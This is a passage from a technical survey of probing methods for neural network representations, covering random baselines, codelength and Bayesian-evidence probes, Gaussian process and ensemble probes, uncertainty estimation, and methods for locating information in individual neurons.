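The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT's layers add nothing about sentiment, because the test used only 20 random networks. With 20, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is barely below the usual threshold of 0.05. If even one random network matches the trained one, p rises to 0.095. A few hundred random networks would give a much more precise test. Méloux and colleagues themselves call passing such a test "a very low bar". Passing shows that training made a property easier to read, but not that the network uses it.

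A random network also differs from a trained one in many ways. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, separate some of these differences in image classifiers. They take small patches of the input to a layer and fit a decoder that reconstructs each patch from the layer's output. The score is R², the share of the variation in the patches that the reconstruction captures. In 10 of 13 models, trained layers scored lower on average than random ones. A classifier may do better by discarding details that don't matter to the class, so a lower score doesn't mean that training failed.

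They then copied one property at a time from the trained weights to a random layer. Copying the singular vectors, which are the directions in which the weights act, raised the score in 11 of 13 models. Copying either the strengths along those directions or how often each unit is active lowered it in all 13. In ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, these three changes shifted the score by an average of +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022 respectively, while the overall difference between trained and random layers was only −0.003. A researcher who compared only trained and random layers might have concluded that training changed almost nothing.

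Spiridonov and colleagues used a linear decoder for their main results and checked wider nonlinear ones by training them on shuffled targets. They had decided beforehand that at least 90% of layers should have an R² below 0.1 on this check, but only 58% did. The difference between trained and random layers was more reliable, with the same sign under the linear decoder and the widest nonlinear one in 18 of 20 cases. A probe trained on another model's hidden states can also serve as a baseline.

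Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, randomise the probe instead of the network. They draw 256 random sets of weights, never train them, and record the weighted sums they give as an image network learns. Since the weights stay fixed, any change in these sums must come from the network. They then test how well the sums predict the size of the finished network's error on each example. In a network that estimates the orientation of surfaces in photographs, a curve fitted to a single random sum explained about 2.8% of the variation in errors before training and 6.4% afterwards. In an image classifier, the random sums remained about as informative as at the start. Trained linear probes sometimes showed a different trend, so information can become easier to find with a fitted probe without becoming more visible in a random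 direction. The drawback of this approach, reflected in the low percentages, is that a random direction picks up a property only if it happens to point roughly the right way.

### Counting the bits in a probe

Codelength lets the probe learn but includes the cost of what it learned. Voita and Titov reuse Hinton and van Camp's sender and receiver, both of whom now have the hidden states. If both also had a probe with weights w, the sender could transmit the labels in

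−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|hᵢ, w) bits

A label costs little when the probe gives it a high probability and a lot when the probe gives it a low one. But the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the sender must transmit the weights as well. By the bits-back argument, this costs KL(q ‖ prior) bits on average, where q is the distribution over weights that the sender learns from the data. Adding the cost of the labels, averaged over draws from q, gives the variational codelength:

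L = average of [−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|hᵢ, w)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

Training adjusts q to make L as small as possible. A weight that has no effect on the predictions can keep its prior distribution, in which case it adds nothing to the second term. That term therefore depends on how much the probe had to learn from the labels, not just on how many weights it has. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out, L is an upper bound on the length of the shortest possible code, because a better choice of q might give a shorter one.

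Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, half of them "yes". Without a probe, sending them takes 1,000 bits. A linear probe gets 900 right and always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9. The labels then take 900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.322 = 469 bits. A nonlinear probe gets 920 right with a probability of 0.92, which reduces this to 402 bits. If the weights cost 60 bits for the linear probe and 350 for the nonlinear one, the totals are:

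| | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 92% |
| Bits for the labels | 469 | 402 |
| Bits for the weights | 60 | 350 |
| Codelength | 529 | 752 |

The nonlinear probe is more accurate, but it needs only 67 fewer bits for the labels and 290 more for the weights. Which probe needs fewer bits in total depends on the amount of data. With 10,000 labels, if each probe's accuracy and the bits for its weights stayed the same, the linear probe would need about 4,750 bits and the nonlinear one about 4,370.

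Voita and Titov applied the method to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Codelengths are in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

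At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so selectivity would be negative. The codelength was still 1.6 times as long for the random tags. Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 comparison with 10 versions of the probe. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all 10 had a shorter codelength for the real ones. Their training method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. On layer 1, it left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

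Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that had random layers on top of the trained word vectors, using seven tasks and two layers. On parts of speech at layer 1, the accuracies were close, at 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, but the codelengths were 209,000 and 273,000 bits. The trained network had the shorter code in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The exception was layer 2 on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where the trained network had higher accuracy but a slightly longer code, 56,800 bits against 54,300. When Voita and Titov instead calculated codelength by predicting the labels in sequence, the trained network had the shorter code here too, 55,000 bits against 65,000. Small differences in codelength can therefore depend on the method of calculation.

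### Choosing between linear and nonlinear probes

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, use a closely related measure to decide how flexible a probe should be. Instead of fitting one set of weights, they average over all the weights that the prior allows:

evidence = average over the prior of p(all labels | hidden states, w)

A very simple probe has low evidence if no setting of its weights predicts the labels well. A very flexible probe may also have low evidence, because it can produce so many patterns of labels that each gets a small probability.

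Four examples with yes-or-no labels have 16 possible label patterns. Suppose a simple probe can produce four of these patterns and a flexible probe can produce all 16, and each probe's prior gives equal probability to every pattern it can produce. If the true pattern is one of the simple probe's four, the evidence is 1/4 for the simple probe and 1/16 for the flexible one. Otherwise, the simple probe's evidence is zero and the flexible probe's is still 1/16.

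The variational codelength L also approximates the evidence. L equals −log₂(evidence) plus the divergence of q from the true posterior, so it equals −log₂(evidence) when q is exactly the posterior. The two measures differ mainly in how researchers use them. Voita and Titov compare hidden states using the same probe, while Immer and colleagues first find the best probe for each kind of hidden state. Immer and colleagues consider linear probes and networks with one or two hidden layers, and adjust the penalty on large weights.

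In tests on 28 tasks, a nonlinear probe usually had the highest evidence on those about single words and pairs of words, in six languages. This counts against choosing linear probes on the grounds that whatever they find must be easy to extract. On two sentence-level tasks, a linear probe had the highest evidence with every network, but probably because the probes mostly ignored the hidden states and predicted the more common answer. The evidence on those two tasks was not much higher than for random vectors.

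Linear probes can also be too flexible. When Immer and colleagues did not penalise large weights, a linear probe on BERT fitted the training data for German part-of-speech tags much better than the test data. For English tags, the best linear probe had many weights close to zero.

Immer and colleagues never found higher evidence for random vectors than for a trained network, but this test was easy to pass. They drew a new random vector for every occurrence of a word, so the vectors contained no information, whereas an untrained network preserves the identity of words. A harder comparison is with fastText, which had higher evidence than BERT for verb tense and for all the word-level tasks in Turkish. Like codelength, the evidence is a single number for a whole data set, so it doesn't show how certain a probe is about any one prediction.

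### Were the test sets to blame?

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, argue that the problem was largely in the data. They examined 17 data sets often used for probing and found that many test items also appear in the training data with only one label, so a probe can get them right by memorising. They removed these items and compared BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, with randomly initialised copies. On one part-of-speech data set, an ordinary linear probe was then 79.7% accurate on trained BERT and 25.9% on random BERT. They argue that codelength may be unnecessary if accuracy can separate trained and random networks this clearly.

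Their diagnosis fits the earlier results. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, a probe can do no better than chance on a word it didn't see in training, so testing on unseen words would remove the advantage of a probe that memorises. Testing this way is also much simpler than introducing a new kind of probe.

But the experiment doesn't show that the problem codelength addresses came only from the data. The reported percentage drops imply that, before filtering, the linear probe was already about 94% accurate on trained BERT and 63% on random BERT. Filtering widened a gap that was already large, whereas Voita and Titov started with a gap of about two points. Their gap may have been smaller partly because their random ELMo kept its trained word vectors, which made it a much stronger baseline than a fully random BERT. Ray Choudhury and Kalra report accuracy but not codelength on the filtered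 data, so their results don't show whether the two measures would have disagreed.

The filter also removed between 90% and 98% of the part-of-speech test items, leaving only words that were new or had more than one tag in training. Accuracy on these words shows how a network handles difficult cases, but not much about how it handles ordinary ones. On some tasks the filter made little difference. In one filtered data set, a linear probe predicting whether two words were grammatically linked was 64.5% accurate on trained BERT and 63.1% on random BERT. A nonlinear probe reached 86.7% and 80.1%, so the choice of probe still mattered after filtering.

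Ray Choudhury and Kalra also have a theoretical objection. For a simple probe with k weights and n examples, a standard approximation gives the weights a codelength of about (k/2) log n. This is the same for any hidden states of the same size, so comparing codelengths would add nothing to comparing how well the probes fit. The objection has some force for linear probes with plenty of data, but less for Voita and Titov's nonlinear probes, whose final size depended on the labels they had to predict. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say that their paper is not a general criticism of codelength probes. Removing repeated items is a sensible first step wherever enough data remain, but it can't show whether a nonlinear probe's extra accuracy justifies its extra complexity, which is what codelength and the evidence were designed to measure.

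## What does a distribution over probe weights add to a linear probe?

An ordinary linear probe gives a probability for each prediction, but a probability of 0.5 can have two causes. It may reflect aleatory uncertainty, meaning the concept is ambiguous near the hidden state being classified and both labels would remain equally likely however many examples the probe was trained on. Or it may reflect epistemic uncertainty, meaning the probe was trained on too few similar examples and more would help.

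Wang and colleagues use an olive to illustrate the difference between a fuzzy category and uncertainty about what a word means. In a 1978 psychology study, only about 60% of people agreed that an olive is a fruit. They all knew the word "fruit", so the split reflects a fuzzy category. Someone who is shown an olive in a martini glass and told it is a "blicket" might be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is also a blicket, but only because one example doesn't settle what the word means.

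A distribution over classifiers can separate the two cases. If every plausible classifier gives a state a probability near 0.5, the concept is fuzzy there. If half of them give it a probability near 0 and half near 1, the average is also 0.5, but the classifiers disagree because the examples don't yet rule any of them out.

### How a Gaussian process probe works

The method starts from g(h), the probability that a hidden state h has a positive label. Before any examples, g(h) has a Beta(ε, ε) distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. With ε = 1, all values are equally plausible. A larger ε favours values near 0.5, and a smaller one favours values near 0 and 1, which suits concepts that are usually clear-cut. Wang and colleagues use ε = 0.1 in their main experiments.

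Each labelled example then adds a "strength" s to one of the Beta distribution's two parameters. A positive label changes the distribution at that state to Beta(ε + s, ε), and a negative label changes it to Beta(ε, ε + s). With ε = 0.1 and the paper's setting of s = 5, one positive example gives Beta(5.1, 0.1), with mean 5.1/5.2, or about 0.98.

This deals with a single state, but a probe also has to generalise to similar states. Wang and colleagues use Gaussian processes for this, which are probability distributions over functions. A Gaussian process's mean function gives the expected value at each point, and its kernel sets how closely the values at two points are related.

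A Beta variable is equal to t₁/(t₁ + t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are independent positive random numbers from gamma distributions. The method approximates the logarithm of each with a normal distribution, and models the two logarithms with two Gaussian processes, f₁ and f₂. These latent functions stand for the evidence for a positive and a negative label. The label probability is then

g(h) = sigmoid(f₁(h) − f₂(h))

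At every state, both functions start with variance v = log(1/ε + 1) and mean log ε − v/2. With ε = 0.1, the variance is 2.40 and the mean is −3.50.

To add a positive example, the researcher enters an artificial measurement of each function at that state. For f₁, the measurement is log(ε + s) − v′/2, with noise variance v′ = log(1/(ε + s) + 1). With the settings above, the measurement is 1.54 and its noise variance is only 0.18, so it pulls f₁ up strongly. For f₂, the measurement equals the prior mean of −3.50 and has a noise variance of 2.40, so it leaves the mean unchanged. A negative example swaps the two measurements. Since the prior and the noise are both normal, the posterior is normal too, and matrix algebra gives its mean and variance at every state without iterative fitting.

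The kernel makes the method linear. It is

k(h, h′) = v cos θ

where θ is the angle between (h, 1) and (h′, 1), the two hidden states with an extra 1 at the end. The extra 1 does the job of the constant b in an ordinary linear probe. A Gaussian process with this kernel is equivalent to a linear function with random weights:

f₁(h) = w₁·ψ(h) + constant

Here ψ(h) is (h, 1) rescaled to a fixed length, and each weight in w₁ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1.

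The kernel depends on angles, so two states count as similar when they point in similar directions. A state at right angles to all the examples keeps its prior. A state that points almost opposite to a positive example gets a confident negative prediction, even if none of the examples were like it. An ordinary linear probe extrapolates the same way, and putting a distribution over its weights doesn't change this.

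### Judged probability, episteme and alea

Wang and colleagues calculate three quantities from the distribution of g(h):

- *Judged probability* is its mean, and corresponds to the output of an ordinary probe.
- *Episteme* is its negative entropy. It is high when the distribution is concentrated on a narrow range of probabilities, and is meant to show how much the probe knows.
- *Alea* is the average entropy of the label across the plausible classifiers. In the natural units that the paper uses, it runs from 0 for a clear-cut label to 0.69 (1 bit) for a coin toss.

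The Beta model with ε = 0.1 and s = 5 shows what these add. Compare a state unlike any the probe has seen with one that it has seen twice, once with each label:

| | Never seen | Seen once with each label |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of g(h) | Beta(0.1, 0.1) | Beta(5.1, 5.1) |
| Judged probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Alea | 0.13 | 0.65 |

An ordinary linear probe may give 0.5 for both states. In the Beta model, the plausible classifiers for the unseen state mostly give probabilities near 0 or near 1, but they differ on which. For the other state, they give probabilities close to 0.5. The Gaussian process only approximates the Beta model's values. It gives standard deviations of about 0.33 for the unseen state and 0.13 for the other, so the two are still easy to tell apart, but less so than in the exact Beta model.

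Episteme works less well in this example. Beta(0.1, 0.1) has most of its probability near 0 and 1, and a distribution with two narrow peaks has low entropy even when the peaks are at opposite ends. In the exact Beta model, episteme would therefore be 6.3 for the unseen state and 0.5 for the other, although the unseen state should have the lower value. The Gaussian approximation puts them in the right order, at about 0.05 and 0.63. Wang and colleagues present episteme as a simplified form of an older measure, the mutual information between the label and the classifier, which is the entropy of the label minus alea. This is 0.69 − 0.13 = 0.56 for the unseen state and 0.05 for the other, so it is correctly higher for the state where more examples would help. To detect unfamiliar inputs, Wang and colleagues use the variance of f₁ − f₂ instead of episteme, which gives 4.8 for the unseen state and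 0.3 for the other.

*probly* (2026), which presents a software library for uncertainty, compared several measures on ImageNet. The choice of measure mattered there too, because it changed which method seemed to measure epistemic uncertainty best. One measure gives an epistemic uncertainty of zero whenever all the classifiers in an ensemble pick the same most likely class, so it barely separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

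Wang and colleagues also tried their probe on CoCa, a model trained on images and captions. After one positive example, a photograph of a rabbit, the judged probability for another rabbit was 0.96. Adding a dog as a negative example lowered it to 0.60, because CoCa's hidden states for rabbits and dogs are close together. Adding a third example, a rabbit labeled negative, lowered it to 0.37.

For the olive, the probe gave "fruit" a judged probability of 57% with an episteme of 2.3, close to what people say. It gave "blicket" 91% with an episteme of 0.49. The second result seems to conflict with the paper's principle that a probe with little knowledge should not give probabilities near 0 or 1. The cause is probably the prior, under which concepts are usually clear-cut, so a single similar example can move the mean a long way. From the judged probabilities alone, a reader would think the probe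 was more certain about "blicket" than about "fruit."

### Tests on images

The main experiments use 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images of one object in a room. The images vary in the colours of the floor, wall and object, and in the object's size, shape and orientation. Wang and colleagues reduced the colours to warm or cool and the sizes to small or large, and trained three image classifiers. One learned every property except orientation, another only size and shape, and the third only the three colours. They then probed each network for colour and for size and shape.

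An ordinary linear probe was enough to discover which concepts the networks represented well. It had about the same AUROC as the Gaussian process probe, and both could find the colour concepts from as few as 10 examples. Both also showed that the network trained only on size and shape represented colour well, while the network trained only on colour represented size and shape poorly. The first network needed colour to find the object, because colour is the only thing that separates the object from its background in these images.

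The distribution made a difference when the labels were fuzzy. Wang and colleagues randomly changed some positive labels for the colour concepts to negative, so that each positive example kept its label with probability 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A good probe should recover that probability. They compared the Gaussian process probe with an ensemble of 100 linear probes, each trained on a bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement from the same examples.

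The Gaussian process probe's judged probabilities correlated much better with the true ones than the bootstrapped ensemble's did, at every number of examples. When half the positive labels had changed, the Gaussian process probe gave probabilities centred on 0.5 once it had enough examples. The ensemble gave about half of the positive images a probability above 0.8 and about half a probability below 0.2, so its average over all the images was close to 0.5, but its predictions for individual images were badly overconfident. The ensemble also had a higher episteme with two examples than with more.

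This is probably because each hidden state contains many more numbers than there were examples, so a linear probe can fit almost any labels, including the changed ones. Resampling varies the examples used to train each probe, but still trains every probe as if its labels were correct. The Gaussian process probe allows for noise in the labels.

Recovering the fuzziness can lower accuracy. When only a quarter of the positive examples kept their labels, the Gaussian process probe had an AUROC of almost 1 but an accuracy of about 50%. It correctly gave most positive images a probability below 0.5, so it classified them as negative. The ensemble was more accurate because some of its overconfident predictions happened to be right.

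The fuzziness in this experiment came from the labels rather than the network. Wang and colleagues describe alea as how fuzzy a concept is "to the model", but a high value could also come from careless labelling, or from a network that represents two distinct things the same way, as CoCa nearly does with rabbits and dogs. The probe receives only hidden states and labels, so it cannot distinguish these causes.

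The last experiment tested whether the probe could detect inputs unlike its examples. On 3D Shapes, Wang and colleagues mixed 1,024 ordinary images with 1,024 unfamiliar ones. They also ran 10 tests with ImageNet photographs, such as dogs against snakes, using 128 images of each kind. The Gaussian process probe consistently did about as well as the best of the established methods. But the unfamiliar images were all random noise, which is easy to detect because it looks nothing like a photograph.

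Real inputs are more likely to differ in subtler ways, such as a new topic or a longer conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that ordinary probes struggle when inputs shift to long texts or conversations with many turns. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) trained probes to estimate a language model's uncertainty and tested them on other data sets and tasks. Most kinds of probe lost a similar amount of performance, but linear ones could lose substantially more, depending on their training. A distribution over linear weights would be more useful if it gave a warning in these cases, but detecting random noise is weak evidence that it would.

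### Ensembles of linear probes in language models

In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) applied resampling to two Llama-2 models and Gemma-7B. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird", they used GPT-4o to write 5,000 short descriptions about the concept and 5,000 that were not about it. They then trained 1,000 linear probes per concept, each on 1,000 descriptions drawn at random from each group. They fitted a separate normal distribution to each weight across the 1,000 probes and drew new sets of weights from these distributions.

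The trained probes for "bird" pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. The new weights, drawn from within one standard deviation of the mean, had similarities above 0.93. They classified the descriptions about as accurately as the trained probes and sometimes better. This comparison slightly favours the new weights, because Zhao and colleagues tested each trained probe only on descriptions it hadn't seen, but tested the new weights on all 10,000, including those used to train the probes they were derived from.

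Zhao and colleagues also used the weights to steer Llama-2-7B, by adding a "joyful" direction to its hidden states while it wrote angry film reviews. GPT-4o rated the reviews for joyfulness and fluency. The best average joyfulness was 2.98 with weights from the distribution and 3.02 with one linear probe trained on all the data. The results were mixed, though Zhao and colleagues consider their method more robust. Across the nine steering strengths they tried, the single probe produced more joyful text at six, and the weights from the distribution produced more fluent text at six. They averaged the sampled weights before steering, so the test made little use of the distribution.

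Averaging can be useful in itself. *SIFT* (2026) tests detectors that judge whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. More than 80% of the instability in these detectors came from randomness in training. Averaging four copies of a hidden-state detector, each trained with a different random seed, raised its overall score from 0.66 to 0.70. Averaging raised the scores of two other kinds of detector by similar amounts. *SIFT* concedes that simple averaging could have produced much of its own method's advantage.

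How much the copies differ may also help show whether a probe has found something real. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), probes trained on real labels with different seeds converged to almost the same set of directions, while probes trained on control labels did not. One geometric score varied about eight times as much between seeds for the control labels as for the real ones. Changing the seed therefore produces little variety for a well-represented concept, and an ensemble that varies only the seed would give little information about how the probe might behave with different examples. Resampling the examples tests that more directly.

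### Bayesian regression between layers

Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, use Bayesian weights in a different way. They want to predict whether a language model's answer to a multiple-choice question is right. Instead of classifying the hidden states directly, they model how the states change from layer to layer:

1. For each neuron, they fit a linear regression that predicts its change between two layers from the hidden state at the earlier layer. They fit one regression on questions that the model answered correctly and another on questions that it got wrong. Both have normal priors on their weights.
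2. For a new question, they calculate how probable the neuron's actual change is under each regression, and take the logarithm of the ratio.
3. They keep the 100 most informative neurons and combine their scores in a sparse logistic regression, which sets many of its weights to zero.

Suppose a neuron changes by 0.8. The regression for right answers predicts 0.7 and the one for wrong answers predicts 0.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The log-likelihood ratio is (0.7² − 0.1²)/(2 × 0.2²) = 6, so the change is about 400 times as probable under the regression for right answers.

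Dakhmouche and colleagues trained the regressions on 99,842 questions and evaluated the method on about 14,000 others, from the general-knowledge test MMLU. Their baseline was the softmax probability, the probability that the language model gives its chosen answer. The table shows the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones. Every method below the first row also uses the softmax probability, and all the figures are for hidden states at the answer token.

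| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability alone | 0.809 | 0.650 | 0.791 | 0.743 |
| Sparse linear probe on hidden states | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.769 |
| Bayesian regression | 0.812 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.770 |
| Same regression, not Bayesian | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.794 | 0.772 |
| Normal distribution for each neuron, no regression | 0.812 | 0.829 | 0.796 | 0.773 |

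The Bayesian method beat the softmax baseline significantly on three of the four models, by a wide margin on Qwen3-8B. So did the non-Bayesian versions, a result Dakhmouche and colleagues call surprising. The differences among the last four rows are smaller than the variation between test runs. The improvement therefore came from using the hidden states, and the distribution over weights added no measurable benefit.

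There is so much data that the posterior is very narrow, and drawing weights from it gives practically the same regression each time. Each regression uses a 16-number summary of the hidden state, so it has 17 weights to learn, counting the constant. With n examples, uncertainty about the weights adds on average at most 17/n of the noise variance to the variance of a prediction. Even with only 20,000 examples, that is less than 0.1%.

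The Bayesian method was also no better calibrated than the ordinary sparse probe. A probe is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are right. The average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency was 0.03 to 0.04 for the Bayesian method, about the same for the ordinary sparse probe, and 0.09 to 0.26 for the softmax probability. A standard correction, which remaps the scores without changing their order, reduced the softmax probability's gap to between 0.01 and 0.02.

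Dakhmouche and colleagues also report good results on open-ended questions. To save computation in that test, they used a sparse probe on the hidden states and left out the layer-to-layer regressions, so the results don't show whether Bayesian weights help.

### When there are few labels

Across the two sets of experiments, the distribution over weights helped with a handful of noisy examples and made no difference with tens of thousands. Its practical value therefore depends on how often researchers have so few labels.

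Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, trained probes on seven data sets to predict whether language models' answers were correct. Plain linear probes on hidden states were hard to beat. In tests on Qwen3-8B, 128 to 256 labelled examples were enough for useful performance, and more labels brought only modest gains. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, varied the number of labels from 32 to a million on 20 language models. Their probes' error fell towards a floor as the number of labels grew. The part of the error that more labels remove corresponds roughly to epistemic uncertainty about the probe's weights. A distribution over those weights can show how large that part is, but it doesn't lower the floor.

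Fuzziness alone doesn't require a distribution over weights if there are plenty of labels. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trains a single linear probe on 4,000 examples to estimate how confident a language model's verdicts should be. One objective it tests is the squared error (y − p)², where y is the true label and p is the prediction. If 60% of similar examples are positive, p = 0.6 minimizes the average error, so this objective rewards reporting the true frequency. However, the probe's output doesn't indicate whether 0.6 is based on 1,000 similar examples or only three.

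Researchers who want that information can add it to a linear probe after training. The penalty on large weights, which most linear probes already use, is mathematically equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero. The fitted weights are then the peak of the posterior. The Laplace approximation, which *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) describes for the last layer of a network, places a normal distribution around this peak. Its width depends on how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away. For a probe with one weight and a prior variance of 1, the posterior variance is

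1/(1 + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)hᵢ²)

where pᵢ is the predicted probability for example i. If every h is 1 and every p is 0.9, ten examples give a standard deviation of 0.73, a hundred give 0.32, and ten thousand give 0.03.

A distribution like this can also help researchers decide what to label next. In active learning, they label the examples with the most epistemic uncertainty and skip those that are merely fuzzy. Wang and colleagues left this for future work. Baumann et al. (2026), in *Post-Hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models*, put a posterior over the last layers of models that relate images to text. They report better calibration than their baselines, and active learning that needs fewer labels. Their method covers layers of the model itself, so the results are encouraging for probes but don't test them directly.

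The distribution covers only the classifiers that the prior allows, however the researcher obtains it. If a property depends on the hidden state in a way no weighted sum can capture, a distribution over linear probes may give a probability of 0.5 with high confidence. The property would then look like a fuzzy concept, although a nonlinear probe could read it clearly. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) similarly divides the epistemic uncertainty of ensembles of whole language models into a part that an ensemble can detect, through disagreement among its members, and a part that it can't.

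### Comparing the shapes of representations

Researchers can also use a distribution over weights to compare hypotheses about how a network arranges a concept. Numbers might lie along a line in the space of hidden states, for example, or around a circle, with 9 next to 0. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested such shapes in three language models doing two-digit addition and multiplication. They first found the directions in which the average hidden state changes with the value of a concept, such as the last digit of the answer. Then they modelled the position z of each hidden state along these directions as

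z = Wᵀφ(y) + noise

where φ(y) places the value y on the shape, and the matrix W rotates, stretches or flattens the shape to fit. W has a normal prior, and averaging over every possible W gives the evidence for each shape, the same measure that Immer and colleagues used to choose between probes. Kumar and colleagues accepted a shape only if the data were about 150 times as probable under it as under a smooth curve with no repeating pattern.

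The analysis covered many combinations of model, task, layer, concept and data preparation method. In all 338 cases where the evidence clearly favoured one exact shape, that shape was either a torus, which combines two circles, or a "ribbon", a helix whose radius changes with the value. This comparison would not have been possible with an ordinary linear probe, because its accuracy shows that the values are readable but not how they are arranged.

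However, the evidence doesn't show that the shape belongs to the concept, because it could come from a related one. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends entirely on 3 × 7 = 21, so a shape found for the digit 1 might come from the model's representation of 21. Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of such related concepts and fitted the shapes again. The shape's advantage grew in only 19% of 1,330 cases, and they count the shapes in those cases as belonging to the concept. To test whether the models used the shapes, they had to alter the hidden states and see how the output changed. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed every test.

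## Can hiding random sets of neurons show where information is stored?

A probe that reads a whole hidden state can show that the state contains a verb's tense, but not which neurons carry it. Researchers therefore hide most of the neurons from the probe and check how well it predicts the tense from the rest. The information is concentrated if a handful of neurons is enough, and spread out if the probe needs hundreds. Locating the information can also help people control a model's output. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues mention early experiments in which changing a translation system's tense neurons switched its output between past and present.

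The difficulty is that BERT's 768 neurons form 2⁷⁶⁸ sets, far too many to test. There are about 10⁷⁹ sets of exactly 50 neurons alone. A greedy search tests far fewer. It tries each neuron alone and keeps the best, then tries each of the other 767 as a partner for it, and so on. If every trial needs a newly trained probe, choosing 50 neurons takes

768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 probes

for a single property in a single language. (Stańczak and colleagues give 37,893, which is the total for 51 neurons.)

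A greedy search can also miss good sets. Suppose neuron A contains the property plus strong noise, and neuron B contains only the same noise. Neither is very informative alone, but subtracting B from A leaves the property. If a third neuron were moderately informative by itself, a greedy search for two neurons would pick it first and miss this pair.

### Two ways to train only once

Dalvi and colleagues train one linear probe on all the neurons and rank them by the size of their weights. To check the ranking, they set every neuron outside the top 10% to zero and test the same probe again. They also train a new probe on the top 10% alone. The table shows the accuracy for English part-of-speech tags in a translation model. A probe with all the neurons got 93.5%.

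| | Top 10% of neurons | Bottom 10% of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Same probe, other neurons set to zero | 69.8% | 15.8% |
| New probe trained on these neurons only | 89.1% | 80.6% |

The ranking is useful, since the top neurons do better than the bottom ones in both rows. But most of the loss in the first row came from the testing method. The bottom neurons seem almost worthless until a new probe is trained on them.

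The old probe fails because zero isn't a neutral value. Suppose a neuron averages 5 and has a weight of 0.4, so it usually adds about 2 to the weighted sum. Setting it to zero lowers the sum by about 2 for every word. A word whose sum would have been 1 now has a sum of −1, so its probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27.

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, avoid this problem with a Gaussian probe, which involves no random draws. For each value of a property, such as past tense, they fit a normal distribution to the hidden states of words with that value. This gives an average for every neuron and a covariance for every pair. Bayes' rule then turns the distributions into a probability for each value:

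p(value|h) = p(h|value) p(value) / (sum of the same product over all values)

Hiding a neuron means deleting its entries from the averages and covariances. The remaining entries define the correct normal distribution for the visible neurons, so one round of training works for every possible set.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used this probe to study BERT in 36 languages. On average, about 35 of the 768 neurons captured most of the information that the probe could extract about a grammatical property, and two neurons largely separated the English past and present tenses. The probe's weakness is that it assumes neurons' activations follow a normal distribution. When the researchers added neurons that violated this assumption, the estimated information could fall, although extra neurons can never reduce the true amount.

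### Training on random sets

Stańczak and colleagues also used a linear probe, but trained it with some neurons missing. At each training step, they drew random sets of neurons, set all the others to zero, and adjusted the probe's weights to predict the labels from the remaining neurons. Dalvi and colleagues' probe is the special case in which every draw contains all the neurons.

The method also learns which sets to draw. Let C be the set of visible neurons. The data don't specify C, so the model treats it as a latent (unobserved) variable and averages over every possibility:

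p(y|h) = Σ p(y|h, C) p(C), summed over all sets C

The prior p(C) gives every set the same probability. With 2⁷⁶⁸ terms, the sum is impossible to calculate, so Stańczak and colleagues introduce a second distribution over sets, q(C), which is easy to draw from. Multiplying and dividing by q changes nothing:

log p(y|h) = log Σ q(C) × [p(y|h, C) p(C) / q(C)]

The right-hand side is now the logarithm of an average over sets drawn from q. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

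log p(y|h) ≥ average over q of [log p(y|h, C) + log p(C)] + entropy of q

This variational lower bound has the same form as Voita and Titov's variational codelength with the sign reversed, except that q is a distribution over sets of neurons instead of the probe's weights.

Suppose there are only two possible sets, and the probe gives the true label a probability of 0.9 with the first and 0.1 with the second. The exact p(y|h) is 0.5, and its base-2 logarithm is −1. If q draws both sets equally often, the bound is −1.74. If q draws the first set 90% of the time, which is its posterior probability, the bound is exactly −1.

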